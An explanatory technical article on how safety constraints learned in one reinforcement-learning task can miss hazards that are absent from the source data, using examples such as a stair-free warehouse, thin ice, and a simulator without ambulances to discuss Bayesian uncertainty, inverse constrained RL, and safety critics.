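# Hazards absent from the source task: what learned safety constraints miss and what default caution can cover

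## What a constraint learned in one task can say about another

A safety constraint is a rule about what an artificial agent must avoid while it pursues a goal. Engineers write these rules by hand for machines that can go wrong in only a few ways. A delivery robot in a busy building, or a language model that can send emails and delete files, can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to list. Researchers therefore estimate the rules from data, and a rule estimated this way is called a learned safety constraint.

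An agent relies on a constraint learned from source-task data when it acts in a target task, which usually differs a little. A hazard is any state, action or arrangement of objects that leads to harm, whether or not it appears in anyone's data. A novel hazard is one in the target task about which the source task supplied no evidence. The learned constraint is not a reliable guide to such hazards, so the agent may proceed as if they were absent. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances may drive on as if the way were clear when it meets one.

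*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that moves from factory floors to an office, encounters pets for the first time, and tries to wash them with soap. It warns that safety checks relying on trained systems can fail silently on unfamiliar input. The paper also gives a good reason to reuse a constraint. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so knowledge of harms may carry over better than knowledge of goals.

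### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s,a), which gives the harm charged for action a in state s, and a limit d. The problem becomes

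$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the runs that policy π produces, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

Subtracting harm from the reward doesn't always prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this kind of learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In a CMDP, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

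The separation also matters for transfer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An expert passes up a route worth 10, which runs through a certain state, and takes a detour worth 9. One learner infers that the state is off limits, and another infers a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. Both reproduce the expert's behaviour. In a new task where the detour is worth only 8, the first learner still takes the detour, but the second goes through the state because that route is worth 8.5 after the penalty. So a constraint can transfer better than a penalty, provided the danger is the same in both tasks.

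The limit d applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. A CMDP keeps the expected cost down over many episodes but does not rule out individual violations. When costs cannot be negative, setting d to zero gives a hard constraint, which does rule them out. But a hard constraint forbids only what c assigns a positive cost. If c is zero at the top of a staircase, a robot can fall down it without violating the constraint.

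### Where the cost function comes from

Demonstrations are one source of learned constraints. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the algorithm has the reward function and a record of expert behaviour. It compares the expert's route with the route that would earn the most reward, and where the expert gave up reward, it infers that something there is forbidden. Liu and colleagues point out that many different constraints can explain the same behaviour. A common way to choose among them is to keep the smallest forbidden set that explains the behaviour, which leaves everything outside that set permitted.

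A constraint can also come from recorded failures. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) start from runs that a monitor halted at the first unsafe step. That step gets a cost of 1 and every other step gets 0. Their method then spreads the cost back over the steps that led up to the unsafe one, so that approaching another vehicle also has a cost. It cut violations roughly fivefold in simulated driving and on a simulated robot arm, in both cases for the hazard the monitor had flagged. In the driving data, "unsafe" meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle, so all other road hazards counted as 0.

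For language models, the constraint comes from safety post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) formulates this stage as a CMDP, with one model's helpfulness score as the reward and another model's harm score as the cost. Crowdworkers marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 predefined categories, so an answer that does harm only outside those categories gets the same label as a harmless one. The researchers also wanted the constraint to hold for every answer to every prompt, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead.

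In all these records a zero can mean that somebody looked and found no harm, or that nobody looked.

Learned constraints can still help in a new task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) took what an agent had learned about danger in a button-pressing task and transferred it, frozen, to an agent learning a goal-reaching task. The second agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner. An agent that learned about danger from scratch in the goal-reaching task still ended up better, because the two tasks put their costs in different states. For language-model agents, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared two policies on a type of task that neither had trained on. Safety training on the source task reduced profitable rule violations from 45.2% to 27.4% of 62 matched runs.

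### A warehouse with forklifts and no stairs

A small example shows what happens to the part of a constraint that the data don't cover. A delivery robot works in a warehouse with forklifts but no stairs. Its designers describe each moment by two features. x_f is 1 when a forklift is close and 0 otherwise, and x_s is 1 when the robot is at the top of stairs and 0 otherwise. They assume a linear cost, c = w_f·x_f + w_s·x_s, and fit the two weights to the warehouse records. The records contain 99 moments beside a forklift, with an average recorded damage of 10, and thousands of harmless moments in empty aisles. Because the warehouse has no stairs, x_s is 0 in every record.

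Ordinary least squares cannot settle w_s. The weight multiplies zero every time, so −50 fits the records exactly as well as 1,000. Ridge regression, a standard remedy, adds a charge of λ times the squared weights, which gives

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where X has one row per moment and one column per feature, and y lists the recorded costs. Because x_s is always 0, the two weights separate. With λ = 1, the forklift weight is 990/(99 + 1) = 9.9 and the stairs weight is 0/(0 + 1) = 0. It is exactly 0, for any positive λ, and a million more forklift rows would leave it there. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and for this one nothing pulls back.

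A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and updates it. Say the designers give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 10, and individual damage records scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ = 10. The textbook formula, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also take as their starting point, gives the updated covariance of the weights:

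$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \mid \text{data}) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1}$$

The posterior variance of the forklift weight is 1/(99/100 + 1/100) = 1. For the stairs weight it is 1/(0 + 1/100) = 100, a standard deviation of 10, which is the same as in the prior.

| | Empty aisle | Beside a forklift | Top of the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge prediction of cost | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
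| Bayesian mean | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Bayesian standard deviation of expected cost | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The first two rows agree, and they have to. With a zero-mean prior and matching λ, the mean of the Bayesian prediction equals the ridge prediction, as *Beyond Ridge Regression for Distribution-Free Data* (2022) notes, and all the uncertainty sits in the variance. A robot that uses only the mean cannot tell a staircase from an empty aisle. (The 0 under "empty aisle" in the last row is an assumption too: in this model a moment with no features cannot cost anything.)

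The Bayesian fit contains no more information about stairs than the ridge fit does. If the designers had chosen a prior mean of 5, its estimate for stairs would have been 5. But the Bayesian fit also gives a measure of uncertainty that is large where data are missing, and a planner that guards against the worst case can use it.

Most complex cost functions are neural networks, which may output any value for an unfamiliar input. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, randomly changed one layer of a trained network and refitted the next so that the outputs on familiar data barely moved. The resulting networks could still disagree widely on other data. Chance partly determines which of these networks a training run produces.

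Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, across eight datasets of images and text, outputs tended to drift towards one constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was the best single guess for the training data as a whole. They did not study cost models, but a cost model trained with squared error that behaved the same way would drift towards the average recorded cost. If nearly every recorded moment was harmless, that average is close to zero, so the model would tend to predict almost no cost for unfamiliar hazards.

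The usual remedy, training several networks and treating disagreement between them as a warning, works only if the networks have some reason to disagree. Osband and colleagues point out that an ensemble that has seen only zeros may learn to predict zero everywhere. Ridge regression is the extreme case. Its objective has a single minimum, so ten fits from random starting points all agree on a stairs weight of 0. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) mentions the general form of this problem. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four cost estimates, which guards against one estimate being too low but doesn't help when all of them are.

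To fix this, Osband and colleagues propose giving each member its own random draw from the prior and pulling it towards that draw instead of towards zero. In the warehouse, the members would then disagree at the stairs with a standard deviation of 10, which is the exact Bayesian answer. For deep networks the match is only approximate, and Quint warns that an unfamiliar input may not increase disagreement at all.

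### Four ways for evidence to be missing

The Bayesian fit revealed the gap only because somebody had given the robot a stairs feature. Without that feature, the robot's inputs at the top of a staircase would be the same as in an empty aisle, and the fit would give both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0. The robot could not perceive the hazard, just as people cannot see or smell carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. Better statistics on the existing features would not help, so somebody would have to add a detector.

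A child raised in a bungalow who crawls to the top of a staircase for the first time can see the stairs but has no experience of them. The warehouse robot with its stairs feature intact is in the same position. This kind of gap is the easiest to handle because the input itself is unusual, which gives a well-built system something to react to.

Now suppose the warehouse had a staircase all along, behind the canteen, where no parcel ever goes. Years of records contain no falls, because the work never took anyone near it. Similarly, nobody has fallen through the ice on the frozen pond behind an office, because nobody has had a reason to walk on it. That changes the day a hat blows across. Until then, the long clean record looks like evidence that the pond is safe. Demonstrations do not help, because an expert who dreads the ice and one who has never thought about it take the same routes. An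 ICRL algorithm that keeps the smallest forbidden set will not include the pond in that set.

The last kind of hazard is a new and dangerous relation between familiar objects. A space heater and a rack of laundry have both stood in the hall every winter, and one evening somebody stands the rack over the heater. If the linear model is fitted to 99 harmless moments beside a heater and 99 beside laundry, never both at once, with the same prior and scatter as before, each weight comes out at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the two together, the model predicts a cost of 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with a standard deviation of 10 at the stairs. Even the Bayesian fit therefore gives a wrong prediction with little uncertainty, because an additive cost has no term for the combination. A third feature for "laundry on heater" would bring the standard deviation back up to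 about 10, but someone would have had to think of that pair beforehand, and a hundred kinds of object make 4,950 pairs.

### Low predicted cost and high confidence

Operators are likely to be reassured by a low predicted cost and by a high probability on the action the agent has chosen. A low predicted cost is evidence of safety only to the extent that the source task contained situations like the current one and someone would have recorded the harm if it had happened. In the table above, the predicted cost is 0 both at the stairs and in the aisle, but only the prediction for the aisle is based on data.

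Confidence in an action is a separate measure, which reflects how strongly the training data favoured that action in situations that look like the current one. A policy that learns by imitation assigns a probability to each possible movement, and it is confident when most of the probability falls on one of them. A robot that has always rolled forward over clear floor may be very confident about rolling forward at the top of the stairs.

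In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested whether such confidence at least predicts ordinary failure in OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. OpenVLA completed 58 of 100 held-out simulated tasks. Godwin scored its confidence by AUROC, roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure shows lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, where random guessing scores 0.5. The policy's own confidence scored 0.4485. Extra training on recorded successes and failures raised this to 0.73, but task success fell to 55%.

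So developers can make confidence informative. But this experiment defined failure as an unfinished task, so a robot that hurt someone while finishing its task would count as a success. The training also needed recorded failures, and none exist for a novel hazard.

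## Constraints inferred from expert behaviour or past failures

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) learns a cost function from expert demonstrations, which need not include failures. For example, a driver who steers around trees shows where they are without ever hitting one. The alternative is to let a robot fail many times where failure is harmless, usually in a simulator, and train a network to predict failure. Researchers have tried both methods on target tasks that differ from the source task, with good results for hazards that the two tasks share, but the methods miss different hazards.

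### How ICRL turns a detour into a constraint

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, quicker bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge, while the expert takes the upper one. A learner that compares these routes can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

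Their algorithm needs the reward function, the simulator and a set of expert trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. It works in a loop:

1. A neural network ζ gives every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning permitted. The cost of the pair is 1 − ζ.
2. A policy trains in the simulator to collect as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays under a limit close to zero.
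3. The algorithm samples trajectories from that policy and compares them with the expert's. It raises ζ on what the expert did and lowers it on what the policy did.
4. The policy trains again under the new costs. Having lost the lower bridge, it turns to the next most rewarding route, and if the expert avoided that too, ζ falls there as well.

In symbols, step 3 follows the gradient

$$g = \underset{\tau \text{ from expert}}{\text{mean}} \big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big] \; - \; \underset{\tau \text{ from policy}}{\text{mean}} \big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big]$$

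where τ is a trajectory, ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over its steps, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two terms cancel and ζ settles.

The formula assumes that an expert chooses only among permitted trajectories and picks each trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(β·r(τ)), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and β sets how strongly the expert favours higher rewards.

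Suppose a campus delivery robot can take three routes from the gate to the library. The path around the pond earns a reward of 10, and a cut through the loading yard earns 12. Crossing the frozen pond earns only 7, because that route misses the mailroom, where the robot could pick up a second parcel. Forklifts operate in the yard and the ice is thin, so the human expert who steers the robot always takes the path.

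With β set to 1, an expert permitted to use the yard would do so about 88% of the time, and the chance of twenty demonstrations without it would be about one in 10¹⁸. The learner can therefore safely forbid the yard. Once the yard is forbidden, an expert permitted to cross the ice would do so just under 5% of the time. The chance of twenty demonstrations without a crossing is then 38%, so seeing none is very weak evidence that the ice is forbidden. The chance of 200 demonstrations without a crossing is only 0.006%, so by that point the learner begins to treat the ice as forbidden too.

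Forbidding the ice would be useful, but the same calculation also forbids the lawn, the car park and every other route that was merely slow. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a common failure of constraint inference, in which the inferred constraint forbids whatever the expert did not do, safe or unsafe, and is likely to work badly in a task with a different reward. Anwar and colleagues counter it by adding a term that pulls ζ towards 1, to find the fewest constraints that explain the data. This term allows routes across the lawn again, but it may also allow routes across the ice.

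### Which avoided actions receive a cost

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for an expert who always acts optimally. Write Q^r(s,a) for the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards, and V^r(s) for the total from following the expert throughout. The difference A^r = Q^r − V^r is the action's advantage. Q^c and V^c are the same totals for cost. A cost function is feasible if it meets these conditions in every state:

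- for an action the expert takes, Q^c = V^c
- for an avoided action with A^r > 0, Q^c > V^c
- for an avoided action with A^r ≤ 0, Q^c ≤ V^c

If the expert avoids an action with a positive advantage, that action must violate the constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done better by taking it. No constraint is needed to explain why the expert avoids an action with no advantage. Under a hard constraint the expert incurs no cost, so V^c is 0, and since costs cannot be negative, an action with no advantage gets a cost of exactly 0.

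On the campus, each route is a single choice at the gate, so the advantages are simple differences.

| Route | Reward in source | Advantage in source | Inferred cost | Reward in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path around the pond (expert) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Loading yard | 12 | +2 | above 0 | 12 |
| Across the ice | 7 | −3 | 0 | 14 |

In the target task, the robot has an urgent parcel for a building on the far bank, which raises the reward for crossing the ice to 14. The yard is still forbidden. The ice has a cost of 0, like the path, so the robot drives onto the pond without violating its learned constraint.

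If crossing the ice had earned a reward of 10.5 in the source task, the expert's refusal to cross would have given the ice a penalty. Whether the ice gets a penalty depends on the reward the robot could have earned by crossing it, not on how thin it is.

The demonstrations do not require the condition on unprofitable actions, because the expert's path would be just as optimal if the ice had a cost of 5. The condition selects the least restrictive explanation, as does the extra term in Anwar and colleagues' method, and this makes sense if the aim is a useful robot.

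Collecting demonstrations of several tasks in the same place, as Kim and colleagues propose, is a better remedy than forbidding everything. Their example is a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task rewards different shortcuts, so the expert passes up more of them. One demonstrated errand with a large reward across the pond would have been enough to mark the ice as forbidden, provided the expert knew about the ice. But their condition for recovering a constraint exactly is hard to meet. There must be as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each policy must give up some reward because of the constraint. A 7×7 grid with eight possible moves would need 392 policies.

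### What carries over to the target task

Yue and colleagues then ask when a cost function inferred in one task protects an agent in another. They define a region G of state-action pairs that have a positive advantage over the expert in the source task and over a safe expert in the target task. Their Lemma 5.2 proves that, under a hard constraint, an inferred cost function keeps the agent out of G. Every pair in G has a positive cost because of its advantage over the expert in the source task, and a hard constraint bans any pair with a positive cost in any task.

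The loading yard lies in G, with an advantage of 2 in both tasks. The ice has an advantage of −3 in the source and +4 in the target, so it lies outside G and the lemma does not apply to it. The paper's similarity assumption requires only that G be non-empty, so a single shared hazard satisfies it, no matter how many others the target task adds.

Theorem 5.7 in the same paper concerns performance. It bounds how far an inferred cost function misjudges good behaviour in the target task, and the proof gives the bound as

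$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\big(d_1 \sin\theta_{\max} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma_R}\big)^2}{2\eta}$$

Here d₁ measures the error in the inferred cost, and θ_max is an angle that measures how much the transition dynamics differ between the tasks (it is 0 when they are the same). ε₁ is the misjudgement the inferred cost would produce with the target's rewards and the source's dynamics. σ_R and η are positive constants. The theorem assumes that every safe state has at least some minimum chance of being visited, and that the true cost function is the same in both tasks.

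A staircase that exists only in the target task violates that last assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. The thin ice is equally dangerous in both tasks, so the theorem still applies, but ε₁ is large. Under the inferred cost, the safe path looks worse than the ice by 14 − 10 = 4. Nobody can calculate that number in advance without already knowing that the ice is dangerous.

The experiments compared ICRL with inverse reward correction, a method that needs less computation and learns a fixed penalty to add to the reward instead of a separate constraint. Each of the four gridworlds is a 7×7 map with a start, a goal and some blocked cells, each with a cost of 1 for entering. In the source task, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and the agent moves at random 5% of the time. In the targets, the goal rewards are 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent moves at random 10% of the time. Policies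 learned in the targets with the fixed penalties entered blocked cells. With ICRL, the costs fell to 0 and the rewards approached the expert's. The results were similar for a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point, when the researchers scaled its reward by 1.1 and added noise to its observations.

These are good tests of whether a larger reward can make an agent violate a known constraint. They do not test novel hazards, since the target tasks changed only the rewards and noise, not the hazards. They also hardly test the ice case, because when all the reward is at the goal, multiplying it by 7 multiplies every action's advantage by 7 without changing its sign. Apart from the effect of the extra random moves, the same actions are tempting in both tasks, and G covers nearly everything that matters.

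The protection also weakens when the limit on expected cost is above zero. Yue and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.8 and one dangerous cell, whose true cost is 1 (leaving aside discounting, which scales both numbers equally). An inferred cost of 0.85 fits the demonstrations because it is high enough to rule out the route through that cell. In the target task, the robot slips sideways 10% of the time before it gets there, so it reaches the cell only 90% of the time. The route's expected inferred cost falls to 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is under the limit. The agent therefore takes the route, even though its cost function includes the hazard and the true expected cost is 0.9.

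### The constraint includes the expert's brakes

An inferred cost function depends on the source task in another way. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set (states where harm has happened) from the backward reachable tube (states from which harm is unavoidable). For a car in a forest, the failure set is contact with a tree. The tube also includes being two metres from the tree at high speed.

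A safe driver stays out of both. Anyone who enters the tube will reach the failure set, so avoiding one means avoiding the other, and demonstrations cannot tell them apart. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealized form of constraint inference recovers the tube. In the first round a learner with no constraint visits every state with some probability. The best classifier between its states and the expert's then gives each state the score

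$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ(s) is how often each of them visits s. Wherever the expert never goes, the score is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube, in which case the infinite scores mark the tube exactly. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult to guarantee in practice. If the expert skips some safe states, they get infinite scores too, which is the excess caution that Kim and colleagues describe.

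The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. On a straight, narrow road at 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 5 metres to stop, and a loaded truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres. A constraint learned from the car driver's demonstrations therefore forbids being within 5 metres of an obstacle at that speed, while one learned from the truck driver's forbids being within 20 metres of the same obstacle.

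In simulation, the researchers collected demonstrations of about 200 trips around a circular obstacle, using one car with strong control over its speed and steering and another with weak control. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. The errors came partly from regions the experts rarely visited.

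Their analysis finds that transferring constraints between vehicles mostly causes excess caution. An agile car that inherits a sluggish car's constraint keeps more distance than it needs. A constraint inferred from a car that can stop instantly is still safe for a sluggish one, as long as the planner has an accurate model of how its own vehicle moves, because it will start braking early enough to stay out of the forbidden states.

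Many simpler systems only check whether the current state is forbidden. If such a system applies the 5-metre rule to the truck, it reports no violation at 10 metres from the obstacle, even though the truck can no longer stop in time. The source data contained obstacles but didn't show how early a vehicle with weak brakes must brake for them. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every inferred constraint forbids, which should approximate the failure set. A planner with a correct model of the new vehicle could then compute the right tube for it.

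### A critic trained on failures

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, started from failures instead. Their agent first practises in an environment where accidents do no harm, such as a simulator. An indicator I(s) equals 1 when the robot has failed, for instance by falling over, and 0 otherwise. From this practice a network called a safety critic learns to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure:

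$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_safe, between 0 and 1, discounts later failures. In the target task, the agent proposes actions, the filter discards those that score above a threshold ε, and the agent chooses among the rest. If every proposed action scores above ε, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

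Suppose γ_safe is 0.7 and ε is 0.2. An action that makes a fall certain on the next step scores 0.7. If the fall comes four steps later, the action scores 0.7⁴ = 0.24 and the filter still blocks it. At five steps, it scores 0.17 and passes. So the critic, like the backward reachable tube, covers some of the steps before an accident, but how many depends on γ_safe and ε, which the designers must tune.

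Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on runs in which the filter was already active. If the critic learned from all the agent's early behaviour, it would rate even a cautious step as dangerous, because something reckless usually followed. They also favour actions just under the threshold so that the data show where the boundary lies.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated problems. An agent that had to reach a goal near two lava pits failed about 1% of the time while it learned the target task. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and roughly three times as often without the critic. A robot hand that turned a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, though an unfiltered agent did better on the task itself. The critic still helped when the researchers increased the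 friction under the walking robot's feet. In all these tests, the kind of failure was the same in practice and in the target task. For example, the lava pits were the hazard in both, and the walking robot could fail only by falling.

The paper also proves that the agent stays below its failure threshold throughout learning, given four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
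- An action either leads to a given failure state with a probability above ε or never leads there.
- Every safe state offers at least one safe action.
- The practice data cover the states and actions that the agent meets in the target task.

The last of these excludes novel hazards, and Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as future work.

The critic's response to an unknown kind of failure depends on why the failure is unknown. Suppose the walking robot's target task is beside a swimming pool. No practice data resemble the pool's edge, so the critic's score there is an extrapolation. If that score drifts towards the average of the training data, as Kang and colleagues observed in other networks, it will probably be low. Now suppose the robot's motors overheated throughout practice, but the indicator registered only falls. The critic then has plenty of data on overheating,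 all labelled 0. A measure of uncertainty would not help, because the data support its low score. The fine-tuning algorithm also updates the policy but not the critic, so a first accident in the target task would not correct the critic's score.

On the campus, though, the critic has an advantage over ICRL. If the robot had practised in a simulator with thin ice and fallen through once or twice, the critic would give those actions high scores, however little reward they earned. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately use a training method that encourages varied actions, so the robot would probably have tried the ice at some point. But somebody has to build the hazard into the simulator first, whereas ICRL can mark a danger that nobody has suffered, as long as the dangerous action would be rewarding.

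### Allowing for changed dynamics

The friction test suggests a more general approach of preparing an agent for a range of target tasks. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train an agent called the guide in a source task that has costs but no task reward. The guide earns a bonus for moving around, because it would otherwise learn to stand still. During training they disturb it by adding random noise to its actions, letting an adversary push those actions towards high cost, or rewarding it for acting unpredictably. These disturbances stand in for a slippery floor or a heavier load.

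A second agent, the student, learns the target task. It acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. In the experiments, guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance. Some of them transferred with no violations, which none of the guides trained without disturbances did.

Their main theorem states that there is a distance δ such that a policy safe under all dynamics within δ of the source's will also be safe in the target. The proof takes δ to be the largest gap between the source's dynamics and any that the target might have. Designers do not know that gap, and if it is too large, there may be no policy that is safe under all dynamics within it. The relationship between the strength of the disturbance and δ has been proved only in special cases, so the researchers tried different strengths and measured the results.

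The theorem also requires a map from target states to source states, and two target states may share a source state only if every action has the same expected cost in both. The top of a staircase and an empty aisle therefore cannot both map to "empty aisle", but a robot without a stair detector would treat them both that way. The last step of the proof equates costs in the source with costs in the target, so both tasks must assign costs to the same things.

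The handover has a similar limit. The guide never takes over if nothing in the target task registers a cost for thin ice. Even if something does, the guide takes over only after the first cost, when the robot may already be in the water.

*SPiDR*, a method for moving policies from simulators to real robots, takes a similar approach. It trains across many randomized versions of the simulator and builds uncertainty about how they differ from reality into the safety constraint. Both methods allow designers to be wrong about friction or mass, within a range, but neither adds hazards that the simulator lacks, such as stairs.

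### Confidence in the constraint, and in which task

One reasonable response is to make the learner account for how much evidence it has. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a confidence level λ chosen by the user, say 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. If there are few demonstrations, the constraint is tight and the resulting policy earns little reward, which is a sign that the user should collect more demonstrations.

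The method models φ, the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe, with a beta distribution. Its two parameters, minus 1 each, act roughly as counts of evidence for and against safety. Instead of the average, the method uses φ*, the value that φ exceeds with probability λ. If n demonstrations support a trajectory and none count against it, then

$$\varphi^* = (1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)}$$

At 90% confidence, the score φ* is 0.98 with 99 supporting demonstrations, 0.79 with nine and 0.10 with none. This looks like default caution, because a trajectory that resembles no demonstration starts with a very low score.

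A neural network produces the counts by comparing the new trajectory with each demonstration, and it can misjudge which ones the trajectory resembles. It learns to compare from source-task trajectories, and this training doesn't ensure low counts for an unfamiliar one. Crossing the ice looks much like following the path because both are flat, open and free of forklifts. If the network counts the path demonstrations in favour of the crossing, φ* rises and the crossing passes with high confidence.

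The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At 70% confidence, violation rates during training fell below 30% for every robot except one with a pendulum, on which the other methods also failed. At 80% confidence, a simulated walker's violation rate stayed below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward. The only violations counted were gaps of less than 20 metres in one highway task and speeds above 40 metres per second in the other.

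Each test used the training environment with new random seeds, so the confidence refers to the source task. It measures how sure one can be, given these demonstrations, that the inferred constraint is as strict as the one the expert followed. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues say that even in the source task the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

Confidence about the target task would also have to account for the chance that the target contains something new, and demonstrations of the source task provide no evidence about that chance. Suppose the campus designers think there is a one in five chance that the robot's new round includes a hazard its constraint does not cover. Then their confidence in the constraint for that round cannot exceed 80%, however many demonstrations of the old round they collect.

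## A driving simulator with no ambulances

Demonstrations and confidence levels help only if an agent can tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. The car trained in a simulator without ambulances may be unable to. If it describes nearby vehicles only by size, colour and position, it cannot tell an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it does not pull over. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to define a blind spot, and tests a way for an agent to find its blind spots with limited supervision in the target task.

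### One simulator state for many real ones

The agent learns a policy π_sim in the simulator. The real world has features that the simulator lacks, so several real states can look like the same simulator state. Write f(s) for the simulator state that a real state s looks like. An overseer, either a person or a machine with better sensors, sees the real state and judges the agent's action. A(s,a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in s, and 0 otherwise. A simulator state z is a blind spot if

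$$\exists\, s \in S_{\text{real}} \;\text{ with }\; f(s) = z \;\text{ and }\; A\big(s, \pi_{\text{sim}}(z)\big) = 1$$

A single bad case is enough to make an observation a blind spot. For a car that drives on, "large white vehicle close behind" is a blind spot even if 999 of every 1,000 such vehicles are delivery vans and only one is an ambulance. The definition depends on what the agent does as well as what it sees, so a car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot here, as long as the overseer accepted the needless stops.

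The car is equally uncertain about the ambulance and the van, so its uncertainty cannot reveal the problem. The same was true of the warehouse robot without a stairs feature. More simulator training doesn't help either. The car can safely ignore every large white vehicle in the simulator, so further practice only adds evidence for driving on.

Even training on real roads may not remove the blind spot. Suppose one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, and the penalty is 100 for blocking an ambulance and 1 for a needless stop. The average penalty per vehicle is then 0.1 for driving on and 0.999 for pulling over. If the car cannot tell the vehicles apart, its best rule is to drive on every time, which blocks every ambulance.

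*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) gives a general measure of this loss: the lowest average loss a controller can reach from its own coded description of the world, minus the lowest it could reach from the full state. For the car, the difference is 0.1, because a driver who recognized ambulances would lose nothing. In the paper's own example, two states of a small language model share a code. The average loss on the pair is 0.05 with the full state, and the shared code adds 0.2625.

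Even if a camera records the difference between an ambulance and a van, the network may discard it. In a small maze in *Deep SPI* (2025), two cells need different moves. A network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, received every pixel but gave both cells the same internal representation, so the best it could do was always move right. The paper's method gives states different representations when their values differ, and its agent learned the correct move in each cell. But in a simulator without ambulances, no reward depends on telling an ambulance from a van.

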